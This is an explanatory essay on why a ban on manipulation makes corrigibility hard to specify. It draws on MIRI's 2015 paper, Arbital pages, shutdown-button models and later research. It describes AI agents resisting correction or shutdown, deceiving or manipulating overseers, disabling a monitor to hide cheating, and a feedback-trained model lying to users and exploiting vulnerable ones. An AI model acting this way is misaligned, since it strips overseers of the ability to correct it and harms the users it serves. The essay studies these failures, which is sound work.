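# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why non-manipulation makes corrigibility hard to specify

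## What corrigibility asks of an AI, and why it forbids manipulation

An AI is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its overseers' attempts to correct, modify or stop it, without manipulating or deceiving them. The overseers are the people entitled to correct it, also called programmers, operators or users in the literature. Corrigibility is an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It is appealing because developers will probably make mistakes when they specify an AI's goals, and a system that accepts correction lets them try again.

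*Corrigibility* (2015), a paper for a workshop in Austin, Texas, was the first technical treatment of the concept. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In a post also titled *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, credits Yudkowsky with the concept and Robert Miles with the word.

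MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it took its present name in 2013. MIRI now describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have since made their case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose online supplements discuss corrigibility at length. One supplement, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, says the paper first appeared as a white paper in 2014. In the same supplement, they judge that today's companies are unlikely to make an AI whose corrigibility would survive the transition to superintelligence.

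Much of the detailed argument was published on Arbital, a website that its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. One of the founders recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky pitched the idea around the summer of 2014. The project ended in 2017, and the discussion forum LessWrong took over its pages in February 2025. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says Yudkowsky wrote something like a quarter of a million words for the site. But *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* notes that Soares, Christiano and others also wrote there between about 2015 and 2017, so an Arbital page doesn't necessarily state Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky signed the short pages on manipulating users. The general entry, *Corrigibility*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* dates to 2015, is safer to credit to Arbital.

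### Why an agent protects its goal

The argument starts by modeling a rational agent as one that maximizes a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For each action it could take, the agent calculates the average U of the outcomes that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest average. The calculation does not take into account what the programmers meant U to be.

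Arbital's example is an agent that collects stamps, whose programmers could alter it to prefer bottle caps. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent expects to gather 1,000 stamps if they leave it alone and 50 if they alter it. U counts stamps, so the future with the change scores 50, however many bottle caps it contains. An action that cuts the probability of the change by ten percentage points is then worth 0.1 × (1,000 − 50) = 95 stamps, so the agent has a reason to take any such action that sacrifices fewer than 95 stamps. Barricading the laboratory might take more than 95 stamps' worth of effort, but saying a few well-chosen sentences to a programmer would take almost none.

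An agent does not have to value its own goal to have a reason to preserve it. In a text reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a machine that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. The machine produces cubes, so keeping it as it is leads to more of them. The field calls this an instrumental incentive, meaning a reason to do something because it helps with a goal, although the goal does not mention it. Stephen Omohundro had already named this particular incentive "goal-content integrity" in 2008.

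An agent that maximizes U judges the future by U, so it has reason to object to being altered even if the altered agent would be content with its bottle caps. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with a pill that makes whoever takes it enjoy murder. The person deciding whether to take the pill would object, even though the future murderer wouldn't, because that person judges the future by the values they hold now.

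The agent has a reason to resist correction even if it learns that its programmers intended some other function, U*. Soares and colleagues point out that a change to U* would still rate poorly according to U. Arbital says the agent could prevent the change by deceiving its programmers, so that they never notice it is running on U, or by manipulating them, for instance into believing that they really prefer U. In the worst case, Soares and colleagues add, the agent might behave exactly as U* would require until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and only then pursue U.

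In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues make this argument about "almost all" rational agents, where "rational" has the technical sense of maximizing expected utility. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose utility function rewards it for being altered. The difficulty also arises only above a certain level of ability. Soares and colleagues grant that a simple agent is easy to shut down, because it cannot consider options like disabling the button or manipulating the people near it. The theory cannot settle whether a trained language model is enough like a utility maximizer for the argument to apply. Some evidence comes from a 2024 experiment, cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted modification of its preferences. They say they had been predicting such behaviour for well over a decade. The result shows that the behaviour can occur in a trained model,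 but not that it came from the expected-utility reasoning in the stamp collector example.

### The four conditions

Against this background Soares and colleagues set out what a corrigible agent has to do. They present the list as a minimum, and they thought it important enough that a failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason to give up on a project. In plain words:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
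2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them, even though most utility functions would give it a reason to.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that it creates other agents only if they are corrigible too.

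Arbital's entry describes a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with "what we would intuitively see as attempts to 'correct' the agent", which leaves much to the reader's intuition. Under the entry's definition, the agent should also experience no preference or pressure to interfere. The 2015 paper likewise rejects the idea of a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. Arbital adds a requirement, missing from the paper's list, that the agent not obscure its thought processes from its programmers or operators. This lets overseers learn about the agent without relying on what it chooses to tell them.

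Arbital is more cautious than the 2015 paper about active help. It describes an AI that would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button as having a stronger form of corrigibility, outside the main specification, because people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. The entry doesn't explain why they might prefer this, but the paper suggests one reason: an agent with too strong an interest in being shut down might do harm on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

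Other writers define corrigibility differently. Christiano uses the word in what he calls the broadest possible sense, for AI systems that help him to stay informed about their behaviour, correct his mistakes, make better decisions and remain in effective control of his resources. Recent technical work tends to define it more narrowly. Nayebi (2026) paraphrases five requirements that Soares and colleagues wrote for a toy model of a shutdown button, the first being that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls goals corrigible if they "allow changes requested through designated channels". These definitions are easier to work with mathematically, but a rule about how an AI responds to a request does not by itself cover what the AI may do to people who are still deciding whether to make one.

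### Why the other conditions depend on the ban on manipulation

That silence matters because correction takes several steps. Somebody has to notice that the AI is behaving oddly, judge that the behaviour is a fault, decide to intervene, and then press the button or change the code. The duty to tolerate correction covers only the last step, so an AI meets it without doing anything if nobody ever attempts a correction.

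An AI could keep its shutdown button in working order and stop at once if anyone pressed it, yet still talk its overseers out of pressing it whenever they considered doing so. The button is meant to let human judgement override the AI's, so it serves no purpose once the AI controls that judgement. Soares and colleagues recognised this from the start, listing "psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button" among the options open to a capable agent, alongside disabling the shutdown code and physically blocking the button.

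An AI can also use manipulation to evade its duties to repair safety measures and to keep new systems correctable. It can report a broken safety device in a way that persuades everyone to leave the repair until next year. It can convince its overseers that the new system it is building would run better without a shutdown button, and then build it that way with their approval. In both cases the overseers' consent is worthless because the AI manipulated them into giving it.

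The ban on manipulation also needs the other conditions, because a truthful AI is no use if it cuts the wire to its shutdown button. But an engineer can find a cut wire, while an overseer whom the AI has manipulated may have no sign that anything is wrong.

Shutdown is the most vivid case of an AI having an incentive to manipulate people, but Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that the incentive appears wherever an AI's goal involves steps that pass through people, even if nobody is trying to shut it down. An AI built to carry out its users' instructions will, unless somebody prevents it, predict more success when the instructions are easy, which gives it a reason to steer its users towards asking for easy things.

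### Force, deception, manipulation and advice

A ban on all influence would be simple to state, but it would make the AI useless, because people consult an AI so that its answers can change their beliefs and decisions. The ban therefore has to cover only some kinds of influence.

Suppose an AI runs the pumps and chemical dosing at a city waterworks, and an engineer, Ana, oversees it. She notices that it is adding more chlorine than she expected, and she is thinking of shutting it down. The AI's goal is to keep the water flowing, and a shutdown would interrupt the flow.

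If the AI locks the control room so that she cannot reach the button, it is using force. Her beliefs and wishes don't change, but she cannot act on them.

If the AI tells her that a faulty sensor produced the chlorine figure when it knows the sensor is fine, it deceives her. She can still press the button, but she now has a false belief about whether she needs to.

Now suppose that the AI says only true things. It has learned from a year of messages that Ana dreads criticism from her manager and avoids decisions at the end of a night shift. It waits until five in the morning to mention that the last shutdown brought forty complaints, that her manager questioned it afterwards, and that the chlorine is still within the legal limit. Each statement is accurate, but the AI is still manipulating Ana, because it chose these statements and this hour based on its model's prediction that they would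 keep her away from the button.

The AI could instead give honest advice. As soon as she asks, it tells her that the dosing has risen by a fifth since Tuesday, that it does not know why, that a shutdown would leave two districts without water for six hours, and that a laboratory result is due at noon. Then it leaves the decision to her.

Ana may well leave the AI running after either the advice or the manipulation. Both could be truthful, and their content could even overlap, since a decent colleague might also bring up the forty complaints. The difference is how the AI chose its words, and whether Ana would object if she could see that. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts the existing ideas about manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The incentive to influence Ana can be the same in both cases, because the same AI with the same goal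 is talking to her. Telling them apart therefore depends mostly on intent and covertness, which she cannot determine from a transcript. Arbital's demand that an AI not obscure its reasoning would help, provided that somebody can follow the reasoning.

The founding texts do not clearly distinguish manipulation from coercion. "Corrigibility" (2015) forbids manipulation without defining it, and counts physically preventing a button press among "manipulative" actions. Arbital also classes coercion as manipulation, and warns that conditions for "deception" and "manipulation" that rule out all undesirable behaviour are likely to be extremely difficult to specify. Loose usage does little harm among people, who mostly recognise manipulation once they have the facts. It matters more in the design of a machine that searches for the most effective way to reach its goal, because the best option it finds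 may be one that the definition leaves out.

The people closest to the subject have not claimed to have the definition. Armstrong returned to the topic in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), three years after the joint paper, and Christiano agreed in a comment that if there is a useful concept here, it has "definitely not been pinned down yet". *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* goes further and tentatively suggests that manipulation has no exact definition of the kind alignment needs. It remains an open question whether anyone can state the ban on manipulation exactly enough to build an AI that keeps to it.

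## Why penalties and balanced incentives do not remove manipulation

In 2015, Soares and colleagues found that utility penalties are a generally unsatisfactory way to build a ban on manipulation into an AI, although they are the obvious one. The penalties they considered would lower the AI's utility whenever it manipulated or deceived people, blocked the shutdown button or built new agents without one.

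Yudkowsky and MIRI argue that an agent maximizing U still gains if its programmers believe that U is the U* they intended. A penalty leaves this gain in place and discourages only the ways of producing the belief that fit the code's definition of deception or manipulation. The agent therefore has a reason to search for means of influence that the definition misses.

A bigger penalty doesn't deter tricks that the definition of manipulation misses. The stamp collector gains 95 stamps by making a change to its goal ten percentage points less likely, so a penalty of 100 stamps is enough to deter a trick that the definition covers, but even a million stamps would have no effect on a trick outside it. The argument assumes that the definition has a gap and that the agent is capable enough to find it, so a complete definition would defeat this part of the case.

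Soares and colleagues also object to penalties that leave no gap to exploit. Even if the definition of manipulation is complete and the agent's search turns up nothing, the programmers have still built a machine that looks for ways to mislead them, and they are safe only because it fails. Soares and colleagues consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, and say the programmers should have built a system that doesn't run it. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Their objection is a principle of prudent engineering, not a theorem. It is most persuasive when the agent is cleverer than the people who wrote the definition, since they then have little reason to be confident that the search will fail. An engineer could still keep a penalty as a second line of defence, but it would not make the agent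 corrigible in the 2015 sense, which requires that the incentive to manipulate be absent.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names the general pattern. When a penalty blocks an optimizer's first choice, the next-best option is often the most similar one that the penalty does not cover.

The page illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on any list. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then considers paying humans to do it, and then considers an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The programmers block each of these, and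 the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Eventually it becomes too capable for them to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

After a patch, the AI behaves well until it becomes more capable and finds new options, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that the patch worked.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The AI has to choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion. It has to act in a domain too rich for anyone to check all the similar options. And its programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. Noughts and crosses is not rich enough, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them has the same effect. Nobody can check every sentence an AI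 might say to its overseer.

Arbital's entry on corrigibility applies the pattern to manipulation. An agent penalized for "manipulation" still has strong incentives to get its operators to do what it would have manipulated them into doing, using methods that do not technically count as manipulation. Suppose the designers of the waterworks AI penalize false statements. The AI can still mention the forty complaints to Ana at five in the morning, since they are real. If the designers forbid it to bring up her manager, it can ask a colleague to ring her. If they forbid that too, it can move the chlorine reading to a screen she seldom opens.

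*Corrigibility Transformation* shows the same problem in a small grid world. An agent has to cross a tile that sometimes issues a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. Without intervention, the agent walks straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent's best plan is to take a detour and press the button. If the designer instead rewards acceptance, its best plan is to loop back and trigger requests on purpose. Agents trained on a similar grid almost never behaved as intended, whether they were given extra rewards for accepting updates or forced to accept them. In a grid this simple, a designer could penalize both refusing requests and pressing the button. The paper argues that this stops working once there are too many channels of influence to list, or the AI notices one that people have missed.

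In the comments under Arbital's page, a writer named Paul, evidently Christiano, accepted that penalties fail on a maximizer. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system that maximizes something subject to an ad hoc penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed". The reply was that advanced agents, even those designed to act on people's approval, will probably maximize something over a rich space at some point. The disagreement was over whether the AI systems that matter will be maximizers.

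### The shutdown button as a model

If blocking methods of manipulation one by one fails, a designer might instead try to remove the motive by making shutdown worth as much to the agent as carrying on. Soares and colleagues studied this idea in a toy model with three time steps. First, the agent acts. Then the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent acts again, and this second action may be to shut down.

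The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt at describing the agent's normal task, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
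4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The list contains no general ban on manipulation. Influence over the programmers matters here only as a means of preventing or causing a press.

The simplest combination uses U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if the programmers press it. The agent's behavior then depends on c, the payoff for shutting down. If c is too low, the agent will prefer a costly action that makes a press less likely (Theorem 1 of the paper). If c is too high, it will prefer a costly action that makes a press more likely, such as deliberately doing harm to alarm the programmers (Theorem 2).

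In an example with invented numbers, the agent does its job by default, and the chance of a button press is 0.5. According to U_N, its work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the agent gets a value of c. The agent could instead put some effort into manipulating the programmers, which lowers the value of its work to 9. One manipulation reduces the chance of a press to 0.1, and another raises it to 0.9. The default has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. Trying to prevent the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, and trying to cause it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c.

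| Shutdown payoff c | Default | Manipulate to prevent a press | Manipulate to cause a press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Default |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Cause |

The agent manipulates to prevent the press whenever c is below 7.75, and to cause it whenever c is above 10.25. Between these values it leaves the programmers alone. If the effort of manipulating lowers the value of the work only to 9.9, this safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues note that as manipulation takes less effort, c has to come closer to the value of carrying on. This is a problem for a designer, because a few well-chosen sentences take very little effort.

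In Theorem 1, a "manipulative action" is one that scores worse than some alternative on U_N but makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues state that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Their counterexample is an agent that puts extra work into making a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. Like the lie in the example, that work could lower the agent's score from 10 to 9 and the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, but nobody would call it manipulation. An action can also be manipulative without lowering the agent's score, in which case it does not meet the condition. The theorems therefore describe when an agent has an incentive to change the probability of a press, and anyone who applies them has to decide separately which actions are manipulative.

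### Utility indifference and the coin

A fixed payoff is also fragile, because the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown will stop being so if it wins the lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's that adjusts the payoff for every action the agent might take. If the programmers press the button after action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

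f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a]

E is the expected value. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

In the example, suppose U_S is worth 3. After the default action the correction is 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses. After either manipulation the correction is 9 − 3 = 6, so the agent expects 9 in both cases. The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's choice, so it picks the default. Theorem 4 generalizes this: the agent will not accept any loss of U_N, however small, merely to change the probability of a press. The correction does this without a definition of manipulation, which is an advance on penalties.

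But the agent now ranks actions only by how well they serve U_N when nobody presses the button. If flattering a programmer would get it more computing power for its task, nothing in the scheme discourages the flattery.

Ranking actions in this way also creates new incentives, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. If the agent only watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of building the arm, given that the button is not pressed, is 10, and the agent builds it. The agent acts as though committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called an irrational policy of managing the news.

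The example becomes one of manipulation if people replace the arm. Suppose the programmers tend to shut the agent down when the coin lands heads, perhaps because outcomes that score high on U_N alarm them. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, and the agent's expectation falls to 0. Ridding the programmers of this habit would return it to 5. Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent would have an incentive to modify the programmers. An agent without access to its own button might also commit itself to destructive acts after every poor outcome, so that somebody shuts it down.

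Utility indifference also fails for successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that halts the machines on a shutdown command takes slightly more work, so it yields 9.99 on U_N, while software that ignores the command yields 10. U_S might assign a loss of a million if the programmers press the button and the machines keep running. The correction cancels this loss, so the agent writes the software that ignores the command. According to Theorem 6, this happens however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

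Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes one such proposal, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor put forward in 2016. The agent prepares both for receiving the shutdown instruction and for not receiving it, and ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore has a reason to keep its successors stoppable but none to keep the human properly informed, and a human who lacks the relevant facts may never give the instruction.

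### Later answers to the shutdown problem

The problem remains open. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, lists several types of proposals but still finds theoretical reasons to expect difficulty.

One of those reasons comes from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), which proves three theorems that apply to more kinds of agent than the 2015 results. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. Useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, in both short and long runs. If a short run is paired with a long one in 36 ways, standard consistency conditions allow the agent to lack a preference between the two runs in at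 most 6 of those pairings. Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that would rather have 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up the 50 to avoid being off tomorrow.

Like the 2015 paper, Thornley's model represents manipulation as a change in the probability that the button is pressed and leaves the concept undefined. Thornley discusses training an agent to dislike manipulating the button, the machine-learning version of a penalty. But an agent punished for blocking the button may learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. There seems to be "no simple formula" for what counts as button manipulation, so nobody could be confident that the aversion was general enough, or strong enough to hold when the agent had a lot to gain from manipulation.

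In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to one of the six conditions, that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that an agent with some respect for human wishes would mind once people had asked it to stop, and would take the request as a sign that something was wrong. This is a fair objection to the claim that capable agents will defy an urgent request, but it is weaker against an agent that keeps people from making the request. Thorstad expressly leaves the ban on manipulation and deception outside the paper.

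Several proposals try to remove the motive for interfering with shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. As Thorstad reports, this worked well in small grid worlds, but such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even when the long run would achieve far more. *Corrigibility Transformation* scores each action as if the agent could refuse updates without losing any reward, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent an update that it could simply refuse, and the bonus leads it to accept. In one test, three language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. The rate fell to 1% when their instructions included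 the transformed goal.

The method needs no list of manipulative acts, so it avoids the main weakness of penalties. However, the paper concedes that the method does not strictly discourage preventing updates when the agent gives up nothing by doing so, and persuasion can require giving up very little. The method also leaves the agent's other choices as they were under the original goal, so if that goal rewards steering users towards easy requests, the transformed goal does too.

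Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept the incentive that Theorem 2 warns about. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles to shutdown that people remove once the AI has done useful work. They grant that such an AI may try to manipulate people into switching it off, for instance by producing disturbing pictures when its users asked for cute animals. They argue that this failure is safe because the AI shuts down and its designers can improve the obstacles before trying again. They neither define manipulation nor try to rule it out. Their argument is convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for an AI that could do serious damage before anybody switched it off. A shutdown-seeking AI may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so Goldstein and Robinson do not present it as corrigible.

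Carey and Everitt replace non-manipulation with a condition on the human overseer. A human is "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping the AI would be better for them than letting it continue. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human is vigilant, and can be stopped without causing harm on average. They prove that such an AI is never worse for the human, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. It cannot use threats, lies or omissions to avoid a shutdown that the human needs.

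They acknowledge that other manipulation remains possible. The AI might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the net effect is good. It might even manipulate the human into being vigilant. If leaving the waterworks running really was the better choice, Ana counts as vigilant when she does so, no matter how the AI influenced her. The definition also refers to the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for one that accepts correction.

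Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces non-manipulation with truthfulness. The design ranks five terms so that each outweighs those below it: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing the task. The truthfulness term is defined exactly, as +1 if everything the agent states is true of the world and its own observations, and −1 otherwise. Nayebi proves that the best policy under these terms in a simple off-switch game meets all the 2015 desiderata except the one about successors. A later theorem covers that one for games with many rounds.

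A true but misleading statement gets the full score for truthfulness. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block such statements when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. That term compares what remains possible after the agent acts with what would have remained possible had it done nothing. One suggested measure is whether somebody could still shut the agent down if everyone else behaved as favourably as possible. That measure does not change if Ana can still press the button but no longer wants to.

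The extended version, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that such an agent can still do harm. In the proof, the overseer always lets the agent proceed, even though proceeding is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. An agent that waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact low therefore still produces an outcome worth −2. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. The AI that reminds Ana of forty complaints at the end of a night shift tells her nothing false, but it may be turning her into an overseer who always says yes.

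## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Arbital's *User maximization*, a companion page to Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, attributes the incentive to steer users towards easy requests to the formula the AI maximizes. If programmers tell an AI to maximize a quantity that depends on what a user says or does, they have told it to optimize the user.

Suppose the waterworks AI maximizes the probability of carrying out Ana's instructions. She is about to ask for a hard job, which the AI would complete with probability 0.70 (the numbers are invented). A short chat beforehand would lead her to ask for an easy job instead, which it would complete with probability 0.99. The chat raises the AI's score from 0.70 to 0.99 if "the user's instructions" means whatever she ends up asking for, but not if the programmers fix the hard job as the instruction. In Arbital's terms, fixing it changes the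 instruction from a variable inside the formula to a constant outside it.

Holding the instruction fixed has a drawback, because a correction is also a change of instruction. An AI that scores itself by what Ana wanted yesterday has no reason to welcome her changing her mind today. This remedy also doesn't work for reports and explanations, because their purpose is to change what the reader believes.

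Arbital's entry on corrigibility lists "safe outcome prediction and description" as an open problem. The AI should tell the user what it predicts an action will do, "without putting the user inside an unshielded argmax of maximally effective communication". Argmax picks the available option that scores highest on a given measure. The entry states the problem in one sentence and offers no solution.

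None of these pages contains the claim that informing and manipulating have no natural boundary. Later writers come closest to making it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote in 2024 that he did not know how to define the difference formally. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, reviewed attempts to define the difference and found none that met his needs.

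### Three reports on one plan

An invented example shows why the boundary is hard to draw. The waterworks AI is trying to change its dosing schedule, which requires Ana's approval. It can send her one of three reports, all entirely true. The full report covers everything, including that the new schedule wears out the pumps faster, and has a 0.60 chance of winning her approval. The selective report says little about the pumps and has a 0.80 chance. The tuned report dwells on what her manager would say if the current schedule ever broke the legal limit for chlorine, and has a 0.95 chance.

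An AI that maximizes approval sends the tuned report. A ban on false statements, like the truthfulness term in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't prevent this, because none of the reports contains a false statement. If the designers penalize the AI for frightening the reader, it sends the selective report instead.

The designers might instead reward the AI for leaving Ana with accurate beliefs. Suppose she needs to know whether the new schedule meets the legal limit, what it costs, and how fast it wears out the pumps. The middle columns give the chance that she has the right answer after reading each report, and the last two average those chances using different weights.

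| Report | Legal limit | Cost | Pump wear | Equal weights | Pump wear counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Selective | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Tuned | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The full report is long, and Ana takes in only part of it. With equal weights the tuned report still scores highest, because a worried reader remembers the legal limit very well. The full report scores highest only when pump wear counts for half of the score, and then only narrowly. So somebody has to decide which beliefs matter and how much, because accuracy alone doesn't determine the weights. The AI is also still choosing reports by their effect on Ana, so if frightening her improves her average, it has a reason to frighten her.

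### Explanations that people cannot check

In late 2021 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested that AIs could help people by explaining other AIs. In the published chat log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he imagines an assistant that inspects a neural network, gives its parts names that people understand, and rewrites it as readable code.

Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean several things. An AI that could hand people a textbook on building safe superintelligence would be dangerously powerful, while one that helps with literature reviews is safe but too weak to make a difference. He took Shah's proposal to be a set of training tricks for getting "alleged natural-language translations" of networks, and expected these to be insufficient. He argued that even good translations would only give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning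 to kill them, with no way to make the systems stop. His objection is about how much explanations can achieve, so it would hold even if every explanation were honest.

Later in the same exchange, Yudkowsky describes how a system could come to manipulate people without being given a separate drive to do so. The system is trained on video games, text and practical tasks, and learns that solving some of its problems depends on people. It then makes plans to affect those people, much as it earlier worked out how to deal with the enemies in *Super Mario Brothers*.

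In Shah's later restatement of Yudkowsky's view, reading a plan that an AI only proposes adds no safety, because a superintelligence would have picked one that convinces the reader and still serves its own goals. In the last part of the log, Yudkowsky extends the argument to human ratings. People's ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learns exactly what produces them learns the errors too. If it tests a manipulation and the rating goes up, it correctly concludes that manipulation is part of its objective. More accurate learning makes this worse, just as a better model of Ana would include more about what frightens her.

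Shah was more hopeful about having an AI help the human judge. In a debate, two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner, so a second AI could point out to Ana that the report contains little about the pumps. Yudkowsky asked what people should do once each AI tells them that the other's plan is murderous. The second AI would help at the waterworks, because Ana can go and look at the pumps. Yudkowsky had in mind plans like a string of DNA letters to be emailed to a laboratory, which no reader could check that way.

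### Training a model for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when a language model is trained to please its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk with simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which other language models supplied, and repeated the process. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings and included therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

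Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this and tended to give the model lower ratings if it mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, an omission much like the one in the selective report.

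In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged such habits only in them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

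Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy in a trained model, and a model can cast doubt on a trip without saying anything false.

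The researchers simulated the users in this experiment and deliberately made their feedback exploitable. They concede that the setup for risky advice was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to manipulate users when their feedback rewards it, but not how often real people would reward it. The researchers got the same result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by today's standards.

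### What the person would have wanted

One way to define manipulation is to compare people with what they would have been like otherwise. In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Harms proposed penalizing the AI, as a stopgap, for any difference between a person's values and the values they would have had if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy, which might change someone's values in a way they would welcome. The penalty was a step towards the wider proposal in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) to make human control an AI's overriding objective.

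Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms agreed in the comments and said he did worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. In his view, an AI may tell him that the store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that his objection might be overstated, but he still did not know how to give an AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

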